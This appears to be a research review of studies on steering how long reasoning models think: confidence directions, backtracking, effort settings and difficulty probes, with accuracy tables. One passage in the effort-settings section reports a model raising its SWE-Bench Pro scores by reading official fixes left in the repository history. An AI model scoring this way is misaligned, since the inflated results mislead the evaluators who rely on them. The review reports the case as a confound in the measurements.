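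An unreliable point may still be a real example of the behaviour, because a model that had a 20% chance of checking its work and then did so was still checking. Zhuang and colleagues recorded the activation at the first token of the paragraph, and if that token is "Wait", the activation already reflects the choice to check. Their criticism applies to SEAL's keywords and not to Venhoff and colleagues' labels, which came from GPT-4o, but it may still apply to the token before each labelled passage, where the model had not yet made the choice.

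Filtering improved the results. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model got 60.8% right without steering, 73.4% with SEAL's vector and 78.4% with the new one. The average response fell from 1,547 words to 1,103 with SEAL's vector and 1,008 with the new one. But these tests limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and the same unedited model scored 82.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests, which allowed 16,384 tokens of reasoning. Much of the improvement may therefore come from more responses finishing within the limit.

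Zhuang and colleagues noticed that SEAL's vector can carry information about the question, including its subject and difficulty, because models reflect more at difficult points. They ran the questions alone through the model, found the four directions along which the activations varied most, and removed them from the vector. The new vector still shortened responses by 35%. The separate-signals hypothesis predicts this, although difficulty may still have been readable from other directions.

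### Instructions to think less

Some reasoning models let the user choose low, medium or high effort. Subtracting activations at low effort from those at high effort on the same questions would give a direction for deliberate effort, without mixing in the writing style of a second model. Zhuang and colleagues used a similar method with an instruction to reflect less. They subtracted the activation for the question alone from the activation for the question with the instruction, and steered with the difference.

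The instruction cut the average response from 1,547 words to 1,116. Steering with the vector made from it did not shorten responses, which averaged 1,604 words. So a model can follow an instruction about effort even when adding the average change at one layer does not reproduce the effect. Later tokens can attend to a written instruction throughout the chain, and the information they get from it may depend on the context. A direction extracted from effort settings could fail for the same reason, so it would need its own steering test.

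### Finding confidence at an answer proposal

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after a model reaches an answer. The experiments used three models with 32 billion parameters (Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek's distilled 32B model) and questions from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

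An answer proposal is a sentence in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop soon afterwards. The models averaged 10.2, 6.9 and 5.7 proposals per response, but in 84% to 89% of responses every proposal gave the same answer. Reconsidering after the first proposal therefore usually left the answer unchanged.

To measure confidence, they cut the chain off after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

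$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)$$

A model that gives 7 and 9 a probability of 50% each has a confidence of 8. Cheng and colleagues split the proposals at the median confidence. They then took the difference in means at the last token of the added words, between 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence proposals. The directions from the five benchmarks had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

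For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. The confidence and commitment directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 around the layers that worked best.

### From confidence to backtracking

After a proposal in the middle of a chain, the next word is a backtracking word, such as "Wait" or "But", 52% to 62% of the time, compared with less than 2% after a final proposal. Cheng and colleagues added or subtracted each direction at the last token of the proposal and measured the probability of a backtracking word. They also steered at the end of the confidence prompt to see whether the stated confidence changed. The table shows the best version of each direction for each test.

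| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability, subtracted / added | Stated confidence, subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | Confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
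| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence direction changes backtracking about as much as the commitment direction does, although it comes from answers to a different question. But the commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. One explanation is that the model's confidence affects whether it backtracks, but not the reverse. A simpler one is that the commitment direction mostly acts on particular words. When Cheng and colleagues translated it into vocabulary, its negative side matched words such as "But" and "However". Changing the logits of those words would have little effect on the choice between digits.

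Confidence tends to rise during a chain, so the direction might encode position instead. To test this, the researchers chose high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions. This removed 83% of the positional difference, and the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking. However, they did not match the questions. Harder questions probably supply more of the low-confidence proposals, so the confidence direction may also encode difficulty, even though nobody labelled it.

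The steering vectors in this test were also very large, since a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation at that layer. Cheng and colleagues caution that steering can change backtracking even if the model doesn't normally use the direction to that extent. Without steering, the activation's value along the direction had no correlation with whether a proposal was final in the distilled 32B model, but the correlation was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen. In all three models, the value did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word.

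The written text also affects when the model stops reasoning. At proposals where the model would have backtracked, adding a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X" raised the chance that it ended its reasoning within 128 tokens by 16 percentage points for Olmo, 27 for Qwen and 44 for the distilled model. Steering the last token of the proposal at full strength raised it by 10, 16 and 26 points, and even the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" raised it by 6, 18 and 24. Steering was much better at preventing an immediate "Wait", but that does not necessarily end the reasoning.

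### Steering the rest of the chain

Cheng and colleagues next steered every token after a proposal and compared the remaining length with and without steering. The table shows the change in the number of tokens after proposals in the middle of a chain. The figures in brackets are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over all proposals tested.

| Strength | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen3 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
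|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +3,472 (+0.2) | +2,183 (−0.7) | +7,740 (−7.0) |
| −0.1 | +1,018 (+0.4) | +602 (0.0) | +1,877 (−1.2) |
| 0.1 | −647 (−0.2) | −284 (−0.1) | −751 (+0.1) |
| 0.25 | −1,282 (+0.1) | −618 (−0.6) | −1,239 (+0.4) |
| 0.5 | −1,742 (0.0) | −473 (−3.2) | −1,446 (0.0) |
| 0.75 | −1,906 (−0.6) | +2,170 (−13.6) | −694 (−1.8) |

As steering strength increases from −0.25 to 0.25, length falls steadily in all three models, as expected if the direction affects when they stop. Outside that range, steering can damage the model. At 0.75, Qwen wrote more instead of less, and at −0.5 it wrote 19,624 extra tokens and its accuracy fell by 41 points. The experiment did not test a random direction of equal norm but, as in Sun and colleagues' steering experiments, positive and negative steering have opposite effects, which makes random damage an unlikely explanation.

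The shorter chains contained fewer proposals. At the best positive strength for each model, Olmo made 6.21 fewer proposals, Qwen 1.98 and the distilled model 4.36. The models saved 307, 312 and 332 tokens per avoided proposal, respectively. The similar figures suggest that steering mainly removes rounds of checking, each about 300 tokens long.

Some of those rounds are useful. When Olmo had proposed a wrong answer to a question it could get right, it recovered in 16% of unsteered continuations and 11% of steered ones. When it had proposed a right answer to a question it sometimes got wrong, it kept that answer in 93% of unsteered continuations and 96% of steered ones. These two effects nearly cancel, so average accuracy hardly changed.

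### Waiting 5,000 tokens

In normal use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be, so Cheng and colleagues also steered whole responses at a strength of 0.1, either from the start or after the first 5,000 tokens. The table shows the results on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2026 and OMEGA, and the average change in length over all five benchmarks.

| Model | Steering | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | OMEGA tokens | Average change in length |
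|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | None | 80.8% | 15,788 | 16,237 | |
| Olmo 3 32B | From the start | 75.8% | 14,328 | 14,399 | −15.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | After 5,000 tokens | 79.2% | 14,850 | 14,835 | −7.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 71.7% | 14,537 | 14,857 | |
| Qwen3 32B | From the start | 70.0% | 13,580 | 14,070 | −8.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | After 5,000 tokens | 70.8% | 13,428 | 13,917 | −3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 63.3% | 12,088 | 12,878 | |
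| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | From the start | 60.8% | 9,846 | 10,533 | −20.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | After 5,000 tokens | 58.3% | 10,831 | 11,030 | −10.4% |

Steering from the start shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0%. Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model became overconfident at early steps where backtracking would have helped. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues more generally that a constant push away from overthinking, with no target state, can overshoot into underthinking.

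The AIME result alone is weak evidence for this. Correct attempts fell from 97 to 91 out of 120 (30 problems with four attempts each), and the 95% interval for the change runs from −13.3 to +2.5 points. Olmo's average loss of 2.3 points over all five benchmarks is better established, with an interval from −4.3 to −0.5.

Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering raised Olmo's AIME accuracy back to 79.2% and reduced its average loss to 0.7 points. But the distilled model did worse on AIME with the delay (58.3%) than without it (60.8%), so waiting does not reliably help. Delayed steering also saved fewer tokens on average, partly because many responses to easier questions finish before steering begins.

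On OMEGA, where responses are long, delayed steering still shortened them by 9%, 6% and 14%, and all three intervals exclude zero. In Qwen, it shortened responses slightly more than steering from the start did.

### Stopping during generation

These results are hard to explain if the model fixes its reasoning length before it starts. Steering that begins 5,000 tokens into a response still shortens it, and one extra sentence after a proposal can make the model much more likely to finish. For the control hypothesis to hold, the model would have to keep revising its plan as it reads its own text. The remaining length predicted by Merzouk and colleagues' probe jumped when the model wrote "Wait", and the probe could be tracking these revisions.

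The stopping hypothesis needs no plan. Suppose a model continues after each proposal with probability $b$. It then makes an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-b}$$

proposals. With $b$ = 0.90 it makes 10, about as many as Olmo, and with $b$ = 0.85 it makes 6.7. Lowering the chance of continuing by five percentage points removes a third of the proposals. This may be why a weak push, repeated throughout the response, has a noticeable effect on length.

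Factors other than confidence probably also end reasoning chains. Cheng and colleagues saw models stop working on a problem with remarks about the time already spent, then give an answer without expressing confidence in it.

Difficulty could still affect length through confidence. A hard question may lower the model's confidence in each proposal, so it checks more often. Steering along a difficulty direction might then have no effect if it left confidence unchanged, as in Gjølbye and colleagues' null result. Applying a difficulty probe while steering confidence would test whether the two are separate, but Cheng and colleagues did not do this. If length changed and the difficulty reading didn't, that would support the stopping hypothesis.

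Repeated checking also seems to account for only a small part of the length of responses to hard problems. On AIME, the distilled 32B model makes about five proposals per response at roughly 330 tokens each, or about 1,700 of its 12,088 tokens. For Olmo, the same estimate gives about 3,200 of 15,788. Rounds of checking may be longer on AIME than on the other benchmarks, but even at twice that length they would make up less than half of the response. Most of the extra length on hard problems therefore probably comes before the first proposal, when the model's confidence in its answer can't yet affect whether it stops.

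## How accuracy changes when steering changes length

Steering towards shorter reasoning usually lowers accuracy on hard benchmarks, while steering towards longer reasoning usually brings a small gain or none. The main exceptions are very small models that often fail to finish, and a task on which the unsteered model writes little.

### The results side by side

Each row below gives one result at one steering strength. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and "R1" stands for DeepSeek's distilled models.

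| Study | Direction | Model and benchmark | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy, α = −0.02 | R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | −6% | −12.3 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy, α = −0.05 | R1-Qwen-32B, GPQA Diamond | −20% | −11.0 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy, α = −0.15 | QwQ-32B, GPQA Diamond | −16% | −1.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Confidence, from the start | Olmo 3 32B, AIME 2026 | −9% | −5.0 |
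| Azizi and colleagues | Short minus long answers | QwQ-32B, MATH500 | −51% | +0.4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Less reflection | R1-Qwen-1.5B, MATH500 | −35% | +17.6 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy, α = −0.2 | R1-Qwen-1.5B, predicting program output | −58% | +17.6 |
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Difficulty probe, towards "easier" | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | Shorter | Higher |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy, α = 0.1 | R1-Qwen-32B, GPQA Diamond | +16% | +4.0 |
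| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy, α = 0.2 | QwQ-32B, GPQA Diamond | +22% | −4.7 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy, α = 0.15 | R1-Qwen-32B, predicting program output | +143% | +14.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Long minus short chains | R1-Llama-8B, GSM8K | Longer | About +10 |
| Sun and colleagues | Edited heads (ThinkEdit) | R1-Qwen-14B, five mathematics sets | +3.5% | +1.1 |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Difficulty probe, length removed | R1-Qwen-7B, Codeforces | No clear change | Not reported |

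How much steering shortens the reasoning poorly predicts how much accuracy falls. The distilled Llama model lost 12 points on AIME after a 6% cut in length, while QwQ-32B lost none on MATH500 after a 51% cut. Even on the same benchmark and with the same kind of vector, the distilled 32B model lost far more accuracy than QwQ-32B after a similar cut. Some of the loss must therefore come from how steering changes the content of the reasoning.

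All three cases where shortening clearly helped involve models with 1.5 billion parameters, which often repeat themselves or run out of tokens. The large gain from lengthening came when the distilled 32B model predicted a program's output. It normally writes only about 1,200 reasoning tokens on this task, so it may often stop too soon. Its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 93.6% at a steering strength of 0.15, then fell to 86.0% at 0.2.

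### Which questions depend on length

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that length matters mainly on questions a model solves some of the time. They sampled 64 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH500 from three Qwen3 models. They called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers were correct, hard if at most 25% were, and partly solvable otherwise. To compare questions of different lengths, they converted each answer's length $L$ to

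$$z = \frac{L - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to that question. If correct answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, a 3,000-token answer has a $z$ of 2.

On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at almost every length and dipped slightly for very long answers. On partly solvable questions, accuracy peaked at or just below the average length of correct answers and was lower for shorter and longer answers. On hard questions, accuracy was low at every length, so extra tokens helped little. Gemma 4 models and the distilled Llama model showed broadly similar patterns, though less clearly in some groups.

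This would explain why large cuts in length do little harm to accuracy on MATH500. Most of its questions are easy for strong models, whereas AIME and GPQA Diamond probably contain more questions that these models can only partly solve.

These lengths were sampled, not steered, and a model that is stuck may write more because it is failing. The grouping also exaggerates the contrast. Suppose the lengths of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same mean, but the wrong answers have twice the standard deviation. If the model solves a question half the time, its accuracy falls from 67% at $z = 0$ to 31% at $z = 2$. If it solves the question 95% of the time, accuracy falls only from 97% to 89%, and if it solves it 10% of the time, accuracy falls from 18% to 5%. The relationship between length and correctness is the same in all three cases, but accuracy can change less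 when it is near 0% or 100%.

He and colleagues also shortened answers by training Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for shorter ones. Accuracy hardly changed on the hardest questions and fell a little on the easiest. It rose on many questions that the original model solved 25% to 50% of the time, perhaps because long answers had given the model more chances to abandon a correct approach. So shortening answers can help on questions the model sometimes solves, if it was writing too much.

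Rewarding longer answers did increase their length, but the models repeated themselves more often later in training. If steering towards longer reasoning also adds repetition, that would help explain why it improves accuracy so little.

### The same intervention on two benchmarks

For Qwen3-4B, 416 of the 500 questions in MATH500 are easy, 20 are partly solvable and 64 are hard. Suppose an intervention shortens reasoning and raises accuracy by 1 point on easy questions, lowers it by 10 points on partly solvable ones and has no effect on hard ones. These effects are invented, but the mix of questions is real. The overall change on MATH500 is

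$$0.832 \times 1 - 0.04 \times 10 = +0.43$$

On a harder exam with 20% easy, 50% partly solvable and 30% hard questions, it is

$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4.8$$

One paper could report that steering reduces tokens with no loss of accuracy and another that it causes a serious loss, even if steering had the same effect on each kind of question, because the papers tested different mixes of questions.

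The mix of easy and hard questions also depends on the model. For the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, 396 MATH500 questions are easy and 36 are partly solvable, so the gain shrinks to 0.07 points.

The small number of partly solvable questions also limits the accuracy gain from longer reasoning on MATH500. Raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy on all 20 of them by 20 points would add only 0.8 points overall. The Qwen-based models that Sheng and colleagues steered may have a similar mix of questions, which would help explain why none gained a full point on the benchmark. Reporting accuracy separately for each group of questions would avoid this problem.

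### Unfinished and failed runs

Papers differ in how they handle reasoning that is unfinished at the token limit. Sheng and colleagues stop generation at 16,384 tokens, so a run that reaches the limit usually has no answer to score. Sun and colleagues tell the model to answer at that point. If 10% of runs reach the limit and the model could answer half of them correctly when told to, the second rule gives an accuracy 5 percentage points higher. Shortening the reasoning looks better under the first rule because some runs that would have been cut off and counted as wrong now finish with an answer.

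Leaving out failed runs creates another bias. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both at full precision and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. They counted a run as failed if it repeated itself or did not finish within 2,048 tokens. They measured length only on the remaining runs, but also reported the failure rate because steering towards longer answers tends to exclude the longest runs from this measure.

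Measuring length only on the runs that finish can be misleading. Suppose that without steering, seven answers have 150 tokens and three have 400, for an average of 225. Steering lengthens the seven to 180 tokens and makes the other three hit the limit. Every answer is now longer, but the average over finished runs falls by 20%, to 180. The median, which Bhandari and Wade used, rises from 150 to 180 but still excludes the three answers that hit the limit.

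In their experiments, steering towards longer answers increased length gradually until the models reached the length limit. Steering towards shorter answers cut length by only 12% to 30% before the output suddenly became empty. Quantization did not change this pattern. Output from the reasoning models in the table could be shortened more, perhaps because their reasoning chains contain more unnecessary text. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's typical answer was only about 200 tokens long before steering.

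Failures also distort the measured effect of steering on accuracy. Bhandari and Wade measured how far accuracy on GSM8K fell at the steering strength that produced a chosen share of the maximum change in length. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 points where fewer than 5% of runs failed at neighbouring strengths, and by 53 points where at least 30% did. They recommend ignoring strengths at which more than 10% of runs fail when choosing the point of comparison.

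### Answer formats, small exams and the choice of strength

When a program scores the answers, a change in format can look like a change in ability. When Bhandari and Wade corrected their program for reading GSM8K answers, 1,644 stored results changed. The old version had missed enough correct answers from one Llama run to make it look unreliable. Sheng and colleagues did not report accuracy on programming tasks because they had trouble extracting code in the right format when response length varied. Gjølbye and colleagues used logic puzzles scored on the first verdict in the trace, so a model gets no credit for correcting that verdict later.

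AIME adds sampling noise because it has only 30 problems. With eight attempts at each, suppose the average of $p(1-p)$ over the problems is 0.1, where $p$ is the chance of solving a problem. The difference between two conditions then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1}{30 \times 8}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points, so the 95% margin is about 5.7 points. That is almost as large as the biggest AIME gain that Sheng and colleagues report, 5.83 points. More attempts would reduce this noise, but they would not make the 30 problems more representative.

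Choosing the best steering strength on the test questions inflates the gain further. The distilled Llama model scored 38.96% on AIME without steering and 38.75%, 37.08%, 42.50% and 41.67% at four positive strengths. The best strength gives a gain of 3.5 points, but the average across the four is 1.0 point. Choosing the strength on other questions and testing it once on AIME would give a fairer estimate.

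### Prompts, forced stopping and "Wait"

In direct comparisons, plain text often works nearly as well as steering. Instructions to be brief did almost as well as steering in experiments by Azizi and colleagues and by Zhuang and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues ended more reasoning chains by using one confident sentence than by steering a single token.

Forced stopping ends the reasoning chain at a chosen length, and appending "Wait" prolongs it. Sun and colleagues argue that stopping can leave reasoning incomplete and that "Wait" may not fit what the model was doing, while steering produces complete chains of different lengths. They give two worked examples but no accuracy figures for forced stopping or "Wait". A proper test would compare the methods' accuracy on the same questions at the same average length, counting both the chain and the final answer.

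### Effort settings in newer models

Developers often create built-in effort settings by training models with rewards that depend on length. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effort settings of eight models from mid-2026. The table shows accuracy in percent at low effort and at the highest level tested. In Terminal-Bench, models carry out tasks in a computer's command line.

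| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 |

More effort therefore improves accuracy much more than most steering towards longer reasoning does, especially when the model gets many questions wrong at low effort. The comparison is indirect because the study did not test steering and low effort is already a shortened mode. The gains also level off. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol scored 85.4% at the second-highest effort level and 82.0% at the highest.

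At the higher of those two levels, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks that it had failed at the lower level, but failed eight that it had solved. Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran each task only once per level, and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such reversals about as often as expected by chance. The eight failures are therefore weak evidence that more effort makes particular tasks harder.

The extra cost of higher effort is clearer. On software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. But turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

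Higher effort can also raise scores by leading the model to look up existing solutions more often. On 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at the highest. The software's stored history contained the official fixes, and the model read them in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% of the tasks at both levels.

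Sun, Kwon and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the answer fails a correctness check. This matched or beat constant maximum effort for every model and benchmark, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond. However, the method gives the model a second attempt and needs a reliable check, which users often lack. Letting the models choose their own effort from the task description did not consistently improve on choosing at random.

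## Whether difficulty causes thinking length or only accompanies it

Giving a model a harder problem usually makes it write longer reasoning. It is an open question whether the model's internal encoding of difficulty is part of the cause. A harder problem could also lengthen the reasoning because it takes more steps and leads to more failed attempts, whatever the model encodes about its difficulty beforehand.

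The two experiments most relevant to whether difficulty causes thinking length had conflicting results. Sheng and colleagues changed reasoning length by adding a hard-minus-easy vector to a distilled 7B model. Gjølbye and colleagues added a length-adjusted difficulty direction to the same model and saw no change in length.

### Why the two main experiments disagree

Apart from the model, the two experiments have little in common.

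| | Sheng and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty labels | MATH levels | Success rates of 32 models |
| Source of activations | The token that opens the chain of thought | One point during the chain of thought |
| Type of direction | Difference in means | Ridge probe |
| Length | Left in | Regressed out |
| Layers steered | All | One |
| Tokens steered | All | Chain of thought only |
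| Largest push | 0.2 times the vector at each layer | 3 standard deviations |
| Matched controls | None | Random and orthogonal directions |
| Test problems | Mathematics, science and coding | Competitive programming |
| Effect on length | Large | None detected |

The test problems probably don't explain the change in thinking length. When the 7B model wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, steering with the hard-minus-easy vector increased its reasoning from 1,905 tokens at the lowest strength to 10,233 at the highest.

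The missing control also probably doesn't undermine the positive result. Sheng and colleagues report results for this model at nine steering strengths on three tasks: answering science questions, predicting program output and writing programs. Reasoning length rose with each increase in strength on all three. A random direction might overlap slightly with whatever controls length and produce a small trend, but it would hardly produce a fivefold change.

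The difficulty labels may matter more. Lugoloobi and colleagues concluded that response length follows how hard people find a problem rather than how often the model fails. A direction built from model success rates could therefore miss the kind of difficulty associated with length. The remaining factors are how each group treated length, what type of direction it used, and where and how strongly it steered.

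### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the activations at some layer have two coordinates. Difficulty lies along (1, 0), and the mechanism that sets reasoning length depends on the component along (0.6, 0.8). Steering two units along difficulty adds (2, 0), which raises that component by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

To remove the length component from the difficulty direction, subtract its projection:

$$(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

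This vector has length 0.8, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). Moving two units along it adds (1.6, −1.2). This changes the difficulty readout by 1.6 and the length readout by 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.

| Two units along | Change in difficulty | Change in length readout |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, (1, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Difficulty without length, (0.8, −0.6) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Length, (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 2 |

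Both experimental results can therefore be true of the same model. Adding a hard-minus-easy vector can lengthen reasoning because the vector overlaps with the input to the mechanism that controls length, even if difficulty is not the cause.

In this example, moving along the difficulty direction (1, 0) changes the length mechanism's readout, but this overlap may have no effect on ordinary questions. Suppose the second coordinate falls by 1.5 whenever difficulty rises by 2. The readout then changes by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so harder questions do not get longer chains through this mechanism. Steering along (1, 0) still lengthens the chain because it changes the first coordinate without changing the second.

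The example also shows a weakness of the null result. If the length mechanism depends only on the component along (0.6, 0.8) at this layer, steering cannot change length once that component is removed. The experiment is informative only if later layers could still convert a change in difficulty into a change in length.

### Adjusting for an effect

If the control hypothesis is right, encoded difficulty affects length, so adjusting for length can hide the role of difficulty. A study of whether smoking shortens lives would make the same mistake if it compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally healthy.

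If the control hypothesis is right, a model that gives a hard question a short chain has usually underestimated the question's difficulty. A probe that compares only problems with equally long chains may therefore pick up aspects of difficulty that the model encodes but doesn't use to set length.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let $E$ be the difficulty estimate that the model uses to set length, and $V$ another aspect of difficulty that it encodes but doesn't use. The difficulty label is $y = E + V$ and the length is $L = E + U$, where $U$ covers everything else that affects length. All three are independent, $E$ and $V$ have variance 1, and $U$ has variance 0.25. Regressing the label on length gives a slope of 1/1.25 = 0.8, which leaves

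$$\tilde{y} = y - 0.8L = 0.2E + V - 0.8U$$

Before the adjustment, $E$ accounts for half of the label's variance. Afterwards it accounts for 0.04 out of 1.2, or about 3%. A probe trained on the adjusted label will mostly find $V$, and steering along $V$ will leave length unchanged. The experimenter will see a null result even though encoded difficulty is the main cause of length in this model.

The problem is smaller when length follows the estimate less closely. If $U$ has variance 4, the slope falls to 0.2 and $E$ accounts for 36% of the adjusted label's variance. Gjølbye and colleagues averaged the length for each question over repeated runs. This removes random variation, which probably makes the problem worse.

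This objection weakens the null result, because removing length can hide a real cause. It does not strengthen the positive result, though. When length is left in, a difficulty signal with no causal role can still look like a cause, as in the two-dimensional example.

This objection can be tested by steering with a probe trained without the adjustment, at the same layer and strength. If the adjustment removed the useful part of the signal, the unadjusted probe should change thinking length. If it also has no effect, there must be another explanation. Lugoloobi and Russell changed response length by steering with an unadjusted probe, but their model had no separate chain of thought, and runaway repetition may explain much of the change.

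### Readable directions that steer poorly

Research on tool use shows that the choice between a probe and a difference in means can matter a lot. Language models that can use tools, such as a code interpreter, often call them unnecessarily. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) reduced these calls by steering the model at the headings that begin each step. The steering vector is the average activation at headings that begin a reasoning step minus the average at headings that begin a tool call.

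They compared this vector with four others of the same norm in Llama-3.1-70B, using 200 mathematics problems. The separation score measures how well a direction distinguishes the two kinds of heading, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

| Direction | Separation score | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference in means, adjusted for each coordinate's spread | 0.961 | 0.405 |
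| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The three meaningful directions ranked in opposite orders for reading and steering. Gjølbye and colleagues also rescaled their direction by each coordinate's spread, as in the adjusted difference in means.

Compared with the random direction, the probe still prevented 0.445 calls per problem, or 31% of the 1.445 that the difference in means prevented. If the probe used by Gjølbye and colleagues kept a similar share of the effect on reasoning length, they would have detected it, because the full effect is very large. The type of direction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, although the ratio may be quite different for difficulty.

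Steering along a probe direction may work especially badly in a distilled reasoning model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used questions that tempt people into biases such as ignoring base rates, and steered two models with the same architecture along probe directions for these biases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of biased answers changed steadily with steering strength, from 31% at one end of the range to 69% at the other. In DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model, it varied by at most 5 points, with no steady trend, although a probe could still detect the distinction. They tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best.

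The null result from Gjølbye and colleagues also comes from a probe direction in a distilled model. Sun and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Jayabahu and Adeleke did change reasoning length by steering distilled models, but all three groups used differences between average activations, not probe weights.

Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to adding a fixed vector at a fixed scale, and do not rule out that calibrated steering would work. A long chain of thought may also give a model time to correct a biased first impression. That would explain the failure, which would then not be evidence about reasoning length.

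A property can be easy to read from a model's activations even if no fixed vector controls it, so sometimes no way of choosing the direction helps. Nwadike and colleagues also trained vectors directly to make correct final answers more likely, but these did not reliably improve their small model's answers either.

### Layer and position

Gjølbye and colleagues chose the layer and point in the chain where their probe predicted difficulty best. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gives a reason to doubt this method. Billa tested Gemma-2-2B on prompts that end just before a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". A trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the answer.

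A different measure, the logit lens, predicted where steering would work. It applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer and checks whether the correct word already has the highest score. Across layers, its accuracy correlated with the effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. For these factual prompts, its accuracy was zero in the first 16 of the model's 26 layers, and steering at the middle layer had no effect.

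But a middle layer should be a reasonable choice for steering reasoning length. Sun and colleagues found that steering a single layer worked best in the middle of the network, and Billa reports that a middle layer also works for steering refusals. The choice of layer alone is therefore a weak explanation for the null result.

The logit lens could still quickly compare the two directions, because a single token ends the chain of thought. Multiplying each direction by the output matrix would show whether it raises or lowers that token's logit. If the hard-minus-easy vector lowers it and the length-adjusted direction doesn't, that would suggest the adjustment removed a component that affects when the model stops thinking. This test wouldn't require generating new text, but it would miss any effect that depends on how later layers process the direction.

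A more serious concern is that Gjølbye and colleagues took their direction from one point in the chain but added it at every reasoning token. In the small model that Nwadike and colleagues studied, directions for the same property varied between positions, though differences in means varied less than probe directions. If difficulty directions vary similarly, Gjølbye and colleagues' probe direction may have represented difficulty at only some of the tokens where they added it.

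The steering also left the question's tokens unchanged. Later layers could still read the original difficulty from them through attention.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how much this can matter. They gave models prompts containing examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat".

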